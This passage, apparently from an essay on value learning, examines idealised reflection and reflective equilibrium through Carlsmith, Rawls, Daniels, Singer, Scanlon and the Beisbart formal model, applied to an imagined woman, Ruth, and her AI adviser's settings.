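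Suppose Ruth could spend a year reflecting under either of two procedures. Both include the same history, economics and philosophy, but Procedure A adds the novel and Procedure B adds a month with people her donations have helped. At the end of the year, the makers ask her which procedure should determine what is good for her.

| | Ruth after A | Ruth after B |
|---|---|---|
| What she values | Her own life and pleasures | Strangers' lives as much as her own |
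| What she gives away | Nothing | Half her income |
| What she thinks of A | It freed her from needless guilt | It would have made her selfish |
| What she thinks of B | It would have exploited her pity | It showed her lives she had ignored |
| Which procedure she chooses | A | B |

Ruth chooses whichever procedure she has gone through, so C(A(p)) = A and C(B(p)) = B, even though the two procedures lead her to opposed values. She need not be dishonest or stubborn to choose this way. She judges the procedures partly by the values they lead to, and by then she holds the values that one of them gave her.

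A person who has reflected in a certain way won't always approve of having done so. After A, Ruth might learn that generous people are generally happier than egoists. As an egoist she wants to be happy, so she might wish she had gone through B instead. The test would then exclude A for a reason that has little to do with whether the novel corrupted her.

Brainwashing can easily pass the test. Let W be a procedure that leaves anyone who goes through it wanting only to make paperclips and believing that W enlightened them. Then C(W(p)) = W for every starting person p. Carlsmith argues that anyone who could install the desire could probably install the belief too. The person's later approval therefore gives no information about whether W was faithful to what they cared about before. The same is true of an AI model's approval of its training when the training produced that approval.

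If Ruth must also approve a procedure beforehand, her answer will depend on what she knows about it. If the makers describe A and B only as a year of honest study, she will probably approve of both. If they tell her how each would change her, she may approve only of procedures that leave her values much as they are. So the double test is likely to admit too many procedures when she knows little, and it may stop her from finding out that she was wrong when she knows a lot. It would still exclude W, as long as someone described W to her accurately.

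### Ten copies for a thousand years

As a compromise, Ruth could choose a way of reflecting now, then use further reflection to check her choice. Carlsmith finds that such compromises have no natural stopping point. Suppose that the good for a person is whatever ten copies of them would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may not take any step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after thinking about that step for a thousand years. We could extend this procedure to a hundred copies or a billion years, or add another group to check the checkers, and each addition might catch a mistake that the smaller procedure would miss.

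The original thinking takes 10,000 person-years. If it contains 100 steps, checking them takes another million person-years. If each check also contains 100 steps that need checking, that adds 100 million, and every further level takes 100 times as long as the one before. The definition concerns what the copies would conclude, so nobody has to run them and the amount of thinking isn't a problem. But the definition has to specify the number of levels, and any number seems arbitrary. Having no last level would be worse, because no step would ever finish being checked.

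People ordinarily stop checking once they have found something good enough. A patient can choose a doctor who is better than the others nearby without proving that no better doctor exists. An idealising subjectivist needs more from the procedure R, because R's verdict is supposed to be the standard for everything else. It would be strange if that standard contained mistakes that a slightly longer procedure would have removed.

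If the verdict stops changing once there are enough copies, years and checks, the exact numbers don't matter. The makers could then define R as the verdict that reflection approaches as these numbers grow. But there may be several limits. Suppose, for illustration, that c copies of Ruth thinking for t years would give privacy a weight of c/(c + t). The weight approaches 1 if c grows while t stays fixed, and 0 if t grows while c stays fixed. So "as much reflection as possible" has no definite meaning until somebody says how fast each number should grow.

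### Ruth on an ordinary good day

Rosati proposed a more familiar stopping point in a 1996 paper on what she calls two-tier internalism. As Sobel describes it, her view relies on the desires people would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Norlin quotes her phrase "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and knows the information available to her.

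In the upper tier, Ruth is under ideal conditions and forms wishes about her actual life. In the lower tier, she is having an ordinary good day and decides whether to care what she would want under ideal conditions. If O(p) is Ruth on a good day, then R = C(O(p)). This isn't circular, because we can describe a good day without knowing R.

The proposal excludes W because Ruth would not accept it on a good day, however grateful she might be afterwards. It also prevents her way of reflecting from being determined by a bad mood. A galaxy-sized version of Ruth would have authority over her only if the present Ruth granted it while thinking clearly.

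People already rely on the standard of a good day when they tell a friend to sleep on a decision. Nobody invented it to favour particular values, so it is less arbitrary than ten copies and a thousand years, though one could still ask why a good day is enough and not a good week. The standard is also vague, and someone who thinks that anger reveals what matters may not agree that a calm day is a good one.

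A more serious problem is that good-day judgement can be badly wrong. Suppose Ruth had grown up in a sect that taught her to distrust all outside books. She would reject any way of reflecting that included them, even when she was calm, sober and aware of the information available to her. The makers could add that a good day requires a wider education, but this would be their judgement and not hers.

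Sarch (2010) argues against the requirement behind the proposal, that something can be good in itself for a person only if they can care about it. He concludes that none of Rosati's five arguments for the requirement succeeds and that her two-tier version of it has further problems. If he is right, some things may be good for Ruth even though she could never care about them. Asking her on a good day could still be a sensible rule for an adviser, because the adviser's makers may want her consent for other reasons.

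### Judgements that check one another

On the philosopher Sharon Street's view, the standards for each of a person's judgements about reasons come from their other judgements and the facts, not from a procedure for reflecting. Suppose Ruth thinks she has decisive reason to visit her brother today, and the only way to do so is to take the early train. If she also thinks she has no reason at all to take that train, she is mistaken by her own standards, and we don't need to work out what she would think on reflection to establish this.

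Ruth's opinion about how to reflect is then one judgement among many. She can reject a way of reflecting because it would destroy her affection for her brother, and she can reject an opinion because she holds it only when she is angry. Every judgement is open to correction, and no judgement about method has to come first, so the regress doesn't start. But corrections can come only from the facts and what she already thinks. A perfectly consistent person who valued cruelty would make no mistake by their own standards. Other forms of subjectivism have similar consequences, which many people find hard to accept.

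A person's judgements can also conflict without settling which one to drop. The man with the suit can hold any two of his three views consistently, so he can remove the conflict by dropping any one of them. If he is much surer of two, or his other beliefs support those two, he has a reason to drop the third. Otherwise, his present judgements don't determine which view he should drop, and an adviser that needed an answer would have to get it some other way.

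### When different procedures agree

Who chooses the way of reflecting would matter much less if all reasonable ways led to the same values. Even partial agreement would be enough for many purposes. For example, Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible reflected selves would devote themselves to eating as many bricks as they could, even if they disagreed about much else.

Suppose the makers choose twenty plausible procedures and predict Ruth's verdict under each. If all twenty predicted verdicts favour sharing her location with her family, the adviser can turn sharing on without deciding which procedure is best. If eleven favour letting the shop keep its record and nine oppose it, perhaps "good for Ruth" is vague here. The adviser could then ask her, or choose the setting that is easier to reverse.

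But somebody chose the twenty procedures, and including W might end the agreement. They can probably exclude W without knowing which procedure is best. People who disagree about the best voting rule can still all reject one that would make everyone lose badly. Similarly, Ruth as she is now, Ruth after A and Ruth after B would all reject a procedure that left her wanting only paperclips, but they would not agree about the novel. Calling the difference between A and B vague doesn't help Ruth decide whether to give away half her income or none.

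Some people would argue that Ruth should still act as if reasonable procedures converge. If they do, following one of them will correct her mistakes. If they don't, every outcome is equally good, so she loses nothing. This argument is persuasive for someone with few firm opinions. But if Ruth is already sure that she should help strangers, and the procedures don't converge, following A would mean giving up something she cares about now. She loses nothing only if her present convictions don't matter.

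She could choose a more cautious procedure that might change her mind about which charities to support but not about whether to help strangers. That would protect what she is sure of and still let her learn. But the makers would again be relying on her present attitudes, so if her commitment to helping strangers were a mistake, the procedure would not reveal it.

### Choices that create a standard

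Carlsmith concludes that Ruth's possible reflected selves are best seen as candidate advisers, whom she can trust to different degrees. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, even if every way of reflecting led to it. What someone would value under certain conditions is a fact about them, and they still have to decide how to respond to it.

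On this view, some choices create a standard instead of matching one that already exists. This ends the regress, because nobody has to ratify such a choice. But it may also make the choice seem arbitrary, like a shopper's choice between two identical tins. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out answer to this, but he points out that a person need not be indifferent about such choices. Ruth, unlike the shopper, cares very much whether she becomes an egoist. This difference doesn't show that she has a reason to choose one way.

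Choosing in this sense doesn't replace reflection. Carlsmith imagines ghostly versions of himself who can go anywhere in space and time, copy themselves and found a civilisation. He would be strongly inclined to defer to them at first, but would trust them less as they became harder to understand. Eventually he would be deciding, rather than discovering, whether they had improved or gone wrong.

Carlsmith's conclusion causes trouble for an adviser that acts on predictions. Suppose the adviser correctly predicts that after a year's thought Ruth would commit herself to giving away half her income. If her commitment would make giving half right for her, then giving half isn't right for her yet, because she hasn't committed to it. If the adviser transferred the money now, it would be acting on a decision she hasn't made. It could instead hold the money until she decides. But if the charity needs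 an answer this week, waiting would miss the deadline, and the adviser has to fall back on what Ruth thinks today.

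## How reflective equilibrium answers the charge of circularity

If the adviser relies on what Ruth thinks today, it will rely on some mistaken judgements, and she can look for the mistakes only by using her other judgements. This resembles the argument in which she trusted the session because it had left her trusting it. Moral philosophers have dealt with a similar charge of circularity for decades, because their most common method, reflective equilibrium, uses a person's judgements to test principles and the principles to test the judgements.

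### Goodman's circle

The idea came from logic. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that a rule of inference is justified if it agrees with the inferences people are willing to make, and that an inference is justified if it agrees with the rules. For example, the rule that whatever has always happened will happen again implies that Ruth, who has woken up alive every morning so far, always will. Nobody accepts that, so we amend the rule. In other cases we give up the inference. Ruth hears that a neighbour's new car has broken down and concludes that the model is unreliable. But she also accepts a rule against generalising from one case, and she would rather give up her conclusion than the rule.

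Goodman thought that the agreement people reach in this way between rules and inferences was "the only justification needed for either". Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, report that he admitted the circle and considered it virtuous. His circle is at least better than Ruth's defence of her notebook, which relied on the notebook alone. In Goodman's method, people can reject a rule or an inference when the two conflict, so either can fail. But the same people supply both, so their rules and inferences might agree even if those people reason badly.

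Rejecting all circular support also creates a problem, because if every belief needs support from another, the chain of support never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes two ways to stop it. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from others, and coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another. Most philosophers interpret reflective equilibrium as coherentist.

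### From logic to ethics

John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from considered judgements, which are moral judgements that people make confidently and without obvious sources of error, such as ignorance of the relevant facts, fear, distress, or something to gain from the answer. One of his examples is that racial discrimination is unjust. He called such convictions "provisional fixed points". A principle of justice should normally agree with them, but further thought may still overturn them.

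To test his principles, Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. He compared what they would choose with his considered judgements. Where the two disagreed, he was prepared to change either the description of the choice or the judgement.

Someone who looks only for principles that match their initial judgements, smoothing out a few irregularities, reaches what Rawls and later writers call narrow reflective equilibrium. This method would leave Ruth with a tidier statement of what she already thought, including her prejudices. To reach wide reflective equilibrium, she would also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them.

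In 1979 Norman Daniels developed the wide version by emphasising background theories, which are general views about matters such as psychology, economics or what a person is. Rawls, for example, assumed that people are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one doesn't make up for a harm to another. Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between people were less important, which favours principles that allow such trade-offs. A person deciding whether to accept those principles can therefore ask which account of persons is better, as well as which principles fit more of their judgements.

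### Oona changes her mind about taxes

Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate the method with an imaginary woman, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that nobody's chances should depend on who their parents are. She also thinks that the state should leave people's economic choices alone unless they harm others, and that nobody should be poor when there is enough for all. She sets aside her belief that the American economic system is unjust because she may hold it only out of envy.

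Oona considers two principles. The first is that society should maximise total well-being in the long run. The second is that everyone should have fair and equal access to social advantages, and be allowed to keep what they deserve under rules that most benefit the worst off.

The second principle conflicts with her judgement about taxes, because it promises everyone a good start in life rather than a good life. She could change the principle so that it guarantees more, or she could withdraw the judgement. She asks herself why hard-working people should pay for others to spend their lives surfing, and finds that she is willing to change the judgement. She now thinks taxes should pay for education and healthcare.

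Another conflict comes from Oona's background belief that determinism is true and leaves no room for moral responsibility, which would mean that hard work deserves nothing. If she gave up her beliefs about deserved rewards and economic freedom, the first principle would fit nearly everything else she believes. But she is surer of her moral judgements than of her metaphysics, so she becomes less confident in the metaphysics. Later she learns of an argument that people can be entitled to what they earn without deserving it, and she rewrites the second principle to match.

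So she could have reached either of two coherent systems from the same starting beliefs, and she reached one of them because of how confident she happened to be in each belief. Many descriptions of the method don't specify how to weigh factors like confidence, so Beisbart, Betz and Brun built a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

### Counting the same judgement twice

Wide equilibrium adds support for a principle, but the extra support can be illusory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case that resembles Oona's. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that says so. They then offer a second argument for the principle, that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that, since determinism is true, nobody is responsible for their choices. But they believe in determinism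 because they think nobody should be very badly off. The second argument therefore adds no support, because it relies on the judgement that already supported the principle.

Daniels's remedy is an independence constraint, which requires that the judgements supporting the background theories not be the ones that support the principle. Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because anyone who invented background beliefs to suit their moral judgements would not be following the method. That deals with deliberate cheating, but people can also fit their background beliefs to their moral judgements without noticing. Daniels also wanted the constraint to guard against coincidence. A principle may happen to fit all the cases someone has considered, much as a scientific generalisation may happen to fit the data, and support from an independent theory makes a coincidence less likely.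 DePaul replies that considering more cases would also do this, but there is no obvious reason not to do both.

Daniels's constraint answers the charge of circularity better than calling the circle virtuous does. Each part of Oona's view may depend on the others, but if some of the support for her view comes from economics and some from her judgements about particular cases, the agreement between the two is less likely to come from a single prejudice.

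### Brandt and Singer on coherent prejudice

In 1979 Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given any reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral belief shows how credible it is. A novel can be coherent without being true, so if Oona's starting beliefs have no credibility of their own, it is hard to see how fitting them together could give them any.

Some arithmetic about witnesses shows when agreement counts as evidence. One of ten people has committed a theft, and at first each is equally likely to be guilty. Several witnesses, who have never spoken to each other, then name the same person. Each witness has a chance r of naming the thief, and one who gets it wrong is equally likely to name any of the other nine. If n witnesses agree, the chance that they are right is

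rⁿ ÷ (rⁿ + 9 × ((1 − r)/9)ⁿ).

| Chance that each witness names the thief | One witness | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 56% |
| 10% (a pure guess) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

Agreement among somewhat reliable witnesses is strong evidence, even when each one's testimony is weak evidence alone. Agreement among people who are guessing is no evidence, and agreement among people who tend to be wrong is evidence against what they say. The figures in the table also depend on the witnesses being independent. If the second and third only repeat what the first told them, the chance in the top row stays at 30%.

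Kauppinen and Hirvelä draw on a general result of this kind to argue that coherence can't justify beliefs that have no credibility to begin with. They recommend a version of the method in which considered judgements start with some credibility and coherence increases it. The reason to grant this credibility is that people who are calm, well informed and disinterested tend to judge better on other subjects, so perhaps they do in ethics too. This is plausible, but it makes the method partly foundationalist. It also means that Oona could be wrong to think her perfectly coherent view is justified, if her starting points were less reliable than she believed.

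Peter Singer had questioned that reliability in 1974. He suggested that our judgements about particular cases may come from discarded religions, "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or customs that once helped a group survive. If so, many of Oona's judgements may agree because they share an unreliable source. Singer thought it might be better to forget such judgements and start again from principles as close to self-evident as possible.

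Singer returned to the subject in 2005 with two well-known cases. Most people think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Singer argues that people judge the cases differently because our ancestors had long experience of killing at close range and none of switching trolleys, so only the first provokes a strong emotional response. He considers that difference morally unimportant.

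A defender can accept this argument as part of the method. Singer offers a background theory about where certain judgements come from, and anyone who finds it convincing should revise those judgements. His argument also depends on a moral judgement, that it doesn't matter whether a way of killing is ancient or modern, and somebody would have to judge that his self-evident principles are self-evident. Knight argues more generally in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification must appeal to human judgement somewhere.

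The reply is weaker against errors that people don't know they make. One study found that the order and wording of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Oona can correct for this effect if she has read about it. If she hasn't, the method allows her to build on judgements that she would reject if she knew what caused them.

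### The gambler's fallacy

In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett criticized Goodman's original circle. They presented psychological evidence that plainly invalid rules of inference would count as justified on his account.

The gambler's fallacy is an example of a mistaken inference that can meet Goodman's standard. After a fair coin has come up heads five times, many people think tails is more likely on the next toss. Suppose a man makes this inference whenever he can, and when asked for his rule, he says that a long run of one result makes the other more likely. His rule and his inferences agree, so by Goodman's standard both are justified. But heads and tails are still equally likely on the next toss, because two of the 64 equally likely sequences of six tosses begin with five heads, and one of them ends in heads and the other in tails.

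One reply is that the man has reached only a narrow equilibrium. A wide one would include the calculation about the 64 sequences and the fact that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. He would probably then give up his rule. But if he were stubborn enough, he could reject the calculation instead, and nothing in the method would forbid it.

Another reply is that only the equilibrium of experts, such as statisticians, counts. This gives the right answer about coins, and there is good reason to trust the experts there. If the man regularly stakes 60 pence to win 40 on tails after a run of heads, he will lose an average of 10 pence a bet, whatever he thinks of his rule. Ethics has no such test, so people who disagree about who the moral experts are will usually appeal to the moral views they were already arguing about.

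Stephen Stich later argued more broadly, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, that reflective equilibrium cannot settle the choice between different ways of thinking. A summary in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Collected Papers, Volume 2* presents the problem as whose principles of inference we should use, such as those of analytic philosophers, Westerners in general or East Asians. An AI's makers face the same question when they choose a way of reflecting.

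### Scanlon on the conscientious killer

In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath described someone who follows the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still ends up believing that he should kill people at random. He is confident of this, knows the relevant facts and is calm, so the belief qualifies as a considered judgement. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method admits too many judgements and should exclude those that are unreasonable from the start.

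Yuri Cath replies that one such judgement would not be enough. An ordinary person would soon drop it because it would clash with most of what they believe about killing. To keep it, the man would need a whole set of terrible judgements, and probably some strange background theories as well. Cath thinks it is not obvious that such a man would be unreasonable, as opposed to very wrong. He may be right, but a method that can lead a reasonable person to random killing doesn't offer much assurance to anyone else.

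Defenders of reflective equilibrium usually resist excluding unreasonable judgements in advance, because identifying them would require a moral theory, and the method is supposed to help people choose one. This objection is less convincing for extreme judgements, such as approval of random killing, which hardly anyone needs a theory to rule out.

T. M. Scanlon defends the method by making a weaker claim for it. We can accept that the killer has searched conscientiously for an equilibrium without accepting that he is justified in holding his principles, let alone that the principles themselves are justified. We can retrace his steps and compare them with ours. He may have started from different judgements, adjusted them differently later, or considered different principles. At each point we ask who made the better decision, and we may find that he noticed something we missed. If both routes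 seem equally good, Scanlon thinks the two views may be equally justified.

Critics complain that reflective equilibrium is empty because every objection to it becomes one more consideration for the person to reflect on. Scanlon accepts that the charge is "largely correct", but says that the method still rules out deciding in advance that one class of judgements is already justified or that another should be left out. Singer's suggestion that we forget our judgements about particular cases is therefore ruled out, because it excludes a class of judgements in advance.

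Scanlon's defence depends on who makes the comparison, because we and the killer would each judge the other's steps by our own sense of what is right. This is no special defect for someone deciding what to believe, since everyone has to rely on what seems right to them. It becomes a serious problem if reaching the end of the process is supposed to make the killer's view correct.

### Finding out and making it so

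Reflective equilibrium can be a way to find out what is right, or its result can be what makes a view right. In the first case, the result can be wrong, just as an ordinary watch can show the wrong time. In the second, the result can't be wrong because there is no separate fact for it to match, as with Enoch's imagined watch, whose reading determines the time.

Philosophers usually give reflective equilibrium the first role, or a more modest one. Mikhail, in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, notes that many commentators have expected the method to shed light on moral truth because Rawls took the idea from work on inductive inference. Daniels's earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents it as an account of justification "as contrasted with an account of truth". Rawls once described it as "a kind of psychology", which might reveal the principles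 people are committed to without showing that those principles are true.

The second role belongs to a kind of constructivism, on which torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong is part of a coherent set of moral beliefs. This answers Brandt's question of why a coherent set of beliefs should be likely to match the truth, because the constructivist holds that there is no separate truth for it to match. But most people think that torture would be wrong whatever anyone believed. The view also implies that random killing would be right for Kelly and McGrath's killer, which is the result they feared.

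The best answer to the charge of circularity, Daniels's independence constraint, also works only if reaching equilibrium is evidence that a view is correct. Independent witnesses support one another because there is a thief whom each of them might have identified. If naming someone made that person the thief, it would not matter whether the witnesses had conferred. Similarly, the constraint keeps Oona from counting one prejudice as several pieces of evidence. If her equilibrium makes her view correct, her beliefs are no longer evidence for anything, and the constraint needs another purpose, which might be to make her view more stable or help her understand it.

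Value learning uses reflective equilibrium in both roles. Ruth's adviser is trying to find something out when it predicts her verdict, and its prediction can be wrong. But its design gives the verdict itself the second role, because the adviser has no further standard by which to call the verdict mistaken. This is true even if its makers believe in independent moral truths and chose reflection as the most likely way to reach them. They would think that Ruth's verdict could be wrong, but an adviser built only to follow the verdict would follow it anyway.

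### An inquiry that can't go wrong

In an essay on why people who reject independent moral truth should do moral philosophy, Carlsmith considers the claim that the right answer to an inquiry is whatever answer it ends with. He finds such an inquiry "unconstrained". It could turn toward any goal, such as making as many bricks as possible, and that goal would be the right one if the inquiry kept to it. He compares this to drawing a map when there is no territory.

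The worry is partly exaggerated. Ruth starts with thousands of judgements, and she has to find each revision acceptable before she makes it. An argument for devoting her life to bricks would have to outweigh nearly everything she now cares about. This protects her less the further the method lets her depart from her starting point. Some philosophers, such as Catherine Elgin, give a person's initial commitments some priority, so Ruth would need a reason to abandon hers. DePaul's version allows her to change her mind completely, as a convert to the philosophy of Marx or Nietzsche might.

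This freedom is mostly an advantage if equilibrium is a way of finding out which views are correct, because it lets people escape the prejudices that worried Brandt and Singer. But if equilibrium is what makes a view correct, the freedom leaves the inquiry unconstrained. Allowing Ruth only small changes would constrain the inquiry, but it would also protect her mistakes, as would the cautious procedure that protected her commitment to helping strangers.

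Carlsmith also asks why someone who rejects independent moral truth should look for principles at all, rather than judge each case by intuition and ignore any inconsistency. One objection is that slaveholders could have said the same. This assumes that the slaveholders' intuitions were wrong, and Carlsmith points out that someone who rejects independent truth still has to explain what "wrong" means here. They could answer that many slaveholders contradicted other things they believed, for example about the suffering of people they loved, but a perfectly consistent slaveholder would escape this criticism.

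Carlsmith's own best guess is that ethics is a very general way of deciding what to do. On that view, when Oona changed her mind, she was deciding which taxes to support. She was not discovering a fact about taxes, and she didn't have to suppose that changing her mind made a fact true. She can decide again next year without having to say that the truth about taxes has changed.

### What an AI can take from the method

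Some of the method transfers to an AI quite easily. Ruth's adviser could apply Rawls's conditions by ignoring answers she gave when she was upset or badly informed. It could also apply the independence constraint. The adviser wrote its summary from Ruth's first answers, which partly guaranteed that the two would fit, so it should not have counted the fit as extra support for the summary. The agreement would have meant more if she had separately learned how insurers use driving records and that had led her to the same view.

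Rawls's suggestion that we discard hesitant judgements is riskier. Some philosophers object that a weak conviction may be the start of a better view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person on the far right who feels faintly drawn to equality and liberty. If they discard every judgement they lack confidence in, they lose the ones most likely to improve their views. An adviser that kept only Ruth's confident answers would similarly discard her first, hesitant answer about the shop.

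The method transfers less well where it depends on the person doing the revising. Oona withdrew her judgement about taxes because, when she thought about the surfers, it no longer seemed right to her. An adviser that found the same conflict could predict that she would withdraw the judgement, but could not withdraw it for her in the same sense. Alice Baderin's proposal for a more public form of reflective equilibrium raises a similar difficulty. In her version, a philosopher works out the principles and members of the public supply judgements about particular cases. This has an advantage, because the philosopher's theories haven't already shaped the public's judgements. But when a principle and a judgement conflict, the philosopher can't revise somebody else's judgement, and can only reject it or change the principle.

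The larger difference is that reflective equilibrium can be reopened. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, and he treated his fixed points as provisional. Defenders rely on this whenever they answer an objection by adding it to the things a person should consider. Singer's argument about the footbridge can still change Oona's mind because she hasn't finished reflecting. If an AI had already predicted where her reflection would end and had acted irreversibly on that prediction, the next good argument would come too late to change what the AI had done.

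This hardly matters for most of Ruth's settings, since she can change them back. She can also ask the adviser to list the steps by which it reached a setting, so that she can make the comparison Scanlon recommends and find where she would have decided differently. This would be harder with a machine that acts for all of humanity on predictions about a very long period of reflection, because people might not understand the later steps.

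Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that reflective equilibrium may be best as a method of inquiry, which helps people understand their moral views and defend them to others. Ruth would get neither benefit from a list of settings, even if she would have chosen each one herself. She may not mind this when the question is whether a shop can keep her receipts, but if the adviser told her to give away half her income, she would probably want to understand why.

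## Reflective equilibrium as an algorithm

When Oona withdrew her judgement about taxes and kept most of her principle, she went by how sure she felt of each. Before a computer can do the same, someone must state exactly what counts as a better fit and how much Oona may give up to get it. Beisbart and colleagues did this in 2021, partly to answer the suspicion that reflective equilibrium is a metaphor nobody can spell out consistently.

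### The parts of the model

The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about one topic, each paired with its negation, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. They don't need a view on every sentence, and their commitments may conflict indirectly, but they can't accept both a sentence and its negation. Their theory is a set of principles from the same pool, which must be consistent with one another given the arguments. The theory's content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

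Each combination of commitments C and theory T gets a score, which also depends on the initial commitments C₀:

Z = α_A × A + α_S × S + α_F × F

The weights α_A, α_S and α_F add up to 1. In the paper's main examples they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. If N is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation once, the three measures are:

- Account, A = 1 − (a/N)², is how well the theory fits the commitments. The misfit a rises by 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each implication on which the person has no view.
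- Systematicity, S = 1 − ((m − 1)/k)², rewards a theory with few principles m and many sentences k in its content. An empty theory gets 0.
- Faithfulness, F = 1 − (d/N)², falls with the number d of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. Adding new ones costs nothing.

Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for including faithfulness. The initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and a person who moved too far from them would have changed the subject.

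The program first finds the theory that scores highest with the initial commitments. It then finds the commitments that score highest with that theory, then looks for a better theory for the new commitments, and so on. It keeps the current theory or commitments if nothing scores higher, and chooses at random between new candidates that tie. It stops when neither step changes anything.

The program always reaches such a fixed point. Every change raises the score, so the program never returns to a combination it has left, and a finite pool allows only finitely many combinations. This guarantee is weaker than the one a contraction gives, because different starting points may lead to different results.

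### Ruth's three answers

Before she read the adviser's summary, Ruth was willing to let her family see her location and the shop record her purchases, but not to let the insurer see how she drives. Suppose the pool contains one sentence about each of these kinds of sharing, plus a general rule that she may share information whenever doing so brings a benefit. The rule implies that all three kinds of sharing are acceptable. The pool has four sentences, so N is 4. Ruth has no view on the rule yet, so C₀ contains only her three answers.

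A theory consisting only of the rule has a misfit of 1.3, with 1 added because the rule contradicts her answer about the insurer and 0.3 because she has no view on the rule itself. Account is therefore 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. Faithfulness is 1 because her commitments haven't changed yet. The table compares the rule with some of its rivals.

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
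| The rule | 0.894 | 1 | 0.963 |
| "The family may see her location" | 0.750 | 1 | 0.913 |
| That sentence and "the insurer may not see how she drives" | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| All three of her answers as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.750 | 0.861 |

A list of her answers fits them almost perfectly but systematises nothing, so the program adopts the rule instead. It then holds the rule fixed and searches for the best commitments.

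| Ruth's commitments | Account | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule and all three kinds of sharing | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| The rule, family and shop, with no view on the insurer | 0.994 | 0.938 | 0.992 |
| The rule, family and shop, but not the insurer | 0.938 | 1 | 0.978 |
| Her original answers, with no view on the rule | 0.894 | 1 | 0.963 |

Ruth now accepts the insurer. Another round changes nothing, so the program stops. No other combination of commitments and theory scores higher, and the theory implies all her commitments and nothing else. Beisbart and colleagues call a combination that meets both conditions a full reflective equilibrium.

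Ruth's refusal was outnumbered by two other answers, which a simple rule covered. Nobody gave the program a reason to treat the insurer as harmless. Ruth might have refused because she had once seen an insurer misuse a friend's records, but that experience can't affect the result because the pool contains no sentence about it.

### More weight on the starting point

If we swap two of the weights, so that faithfulness counts for 0.35 and account for 0.10, the program still adopts the rule. But in the next step, reversing her answer about the insurer scores 0.978 and keeping it scores 0.994, so she keeps it.

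The higher weight has protected her answer, but she now accepts a rule together with an exception that the rule forbids. The model allows this because commitments may conflict indirectly. The result is not a reflective equilibrium, since the theory and the commitments contradict each other, but the program still stops there. A person in Ruth's position would probably look for a narrower rule, such as one that excludes anybody who could use the information against her, but that rule isn't in the pool either.

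With systematicity held at 0.55, her answer changes at the point where the other two weights are equal. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024) studies the model and three variants, and finds a similar threshold in the two variants that leave out the squaring. Its appendix, *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, proves that in those variants the highest-scoring combinations keep every initial commitment if faithfulness outweighs account, and are all full equilibria if account outweighs faithfulness. A small change in these two weights can therefore determine whether any of a person's initial commitments are open to revision.

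Suppose instead that faithfulness has a weight of zero and its 0.10 goes to account. The program still ends with Ruth accepting the rule and the insurer, because the first theory has to fit her original answers. But other combinations now score just as high. Ruth would get the same perfect score if her only views were that her family may not see her location and that the rule is false. She would also get it with any single principle, as long as she believed exactly what followed from it. This is a small version of the inquiry Carlsmith called unconstrained.

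Some critics have called reflective equilibrium too conservative, and others too permissive. Beisbart and colleagues think much of this dispute was premature, because in their model the answer depends on the weights. They say defenders of the method could fix one set of weights for everybody, let the weights vary with the topic, or leave them to the person reflecting. With the last option, the method would give little specific advice. If an adviser used the model, the weights would be part of R, the way of reflecting, and somebody would have to choose them.

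### Stopping below the top

The program can stop at a combination that isn't the best available, because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time. Four other sentences show how this happens. Ruth believes that companies must delete her records when she asks, which implies that the shop must. She also believes that her family may know where she is, which implies that her brother Sam may. She accepts all four sentences, and they don't conflict.

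With the paper's weights, the program adopts the two general sentences as principles and then stops, because they imply everything she accepts.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.966 |
| Drop the family principle from the theory only | 0.913 |
| Drop both family sentences from her commitments only | 0.933 |
| Do both at once | 0.975 |

Either change alone lowers the score, so the program never makes it, and it therefore never reaches the better-scoring combination.

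I doubt that Ruth should regret this. The higher score comes from discarding half of her beliefs. Nothing was wrong with them, but one principle is tidier than two. The forum post on friendly AI problems warned about losing values in this way, and the formula rewards it. Some other weights remove the reward. With faithfulness weighted at 0.10, keeping all four sentences scores highest whenever systematicity is weighted below 0.40.

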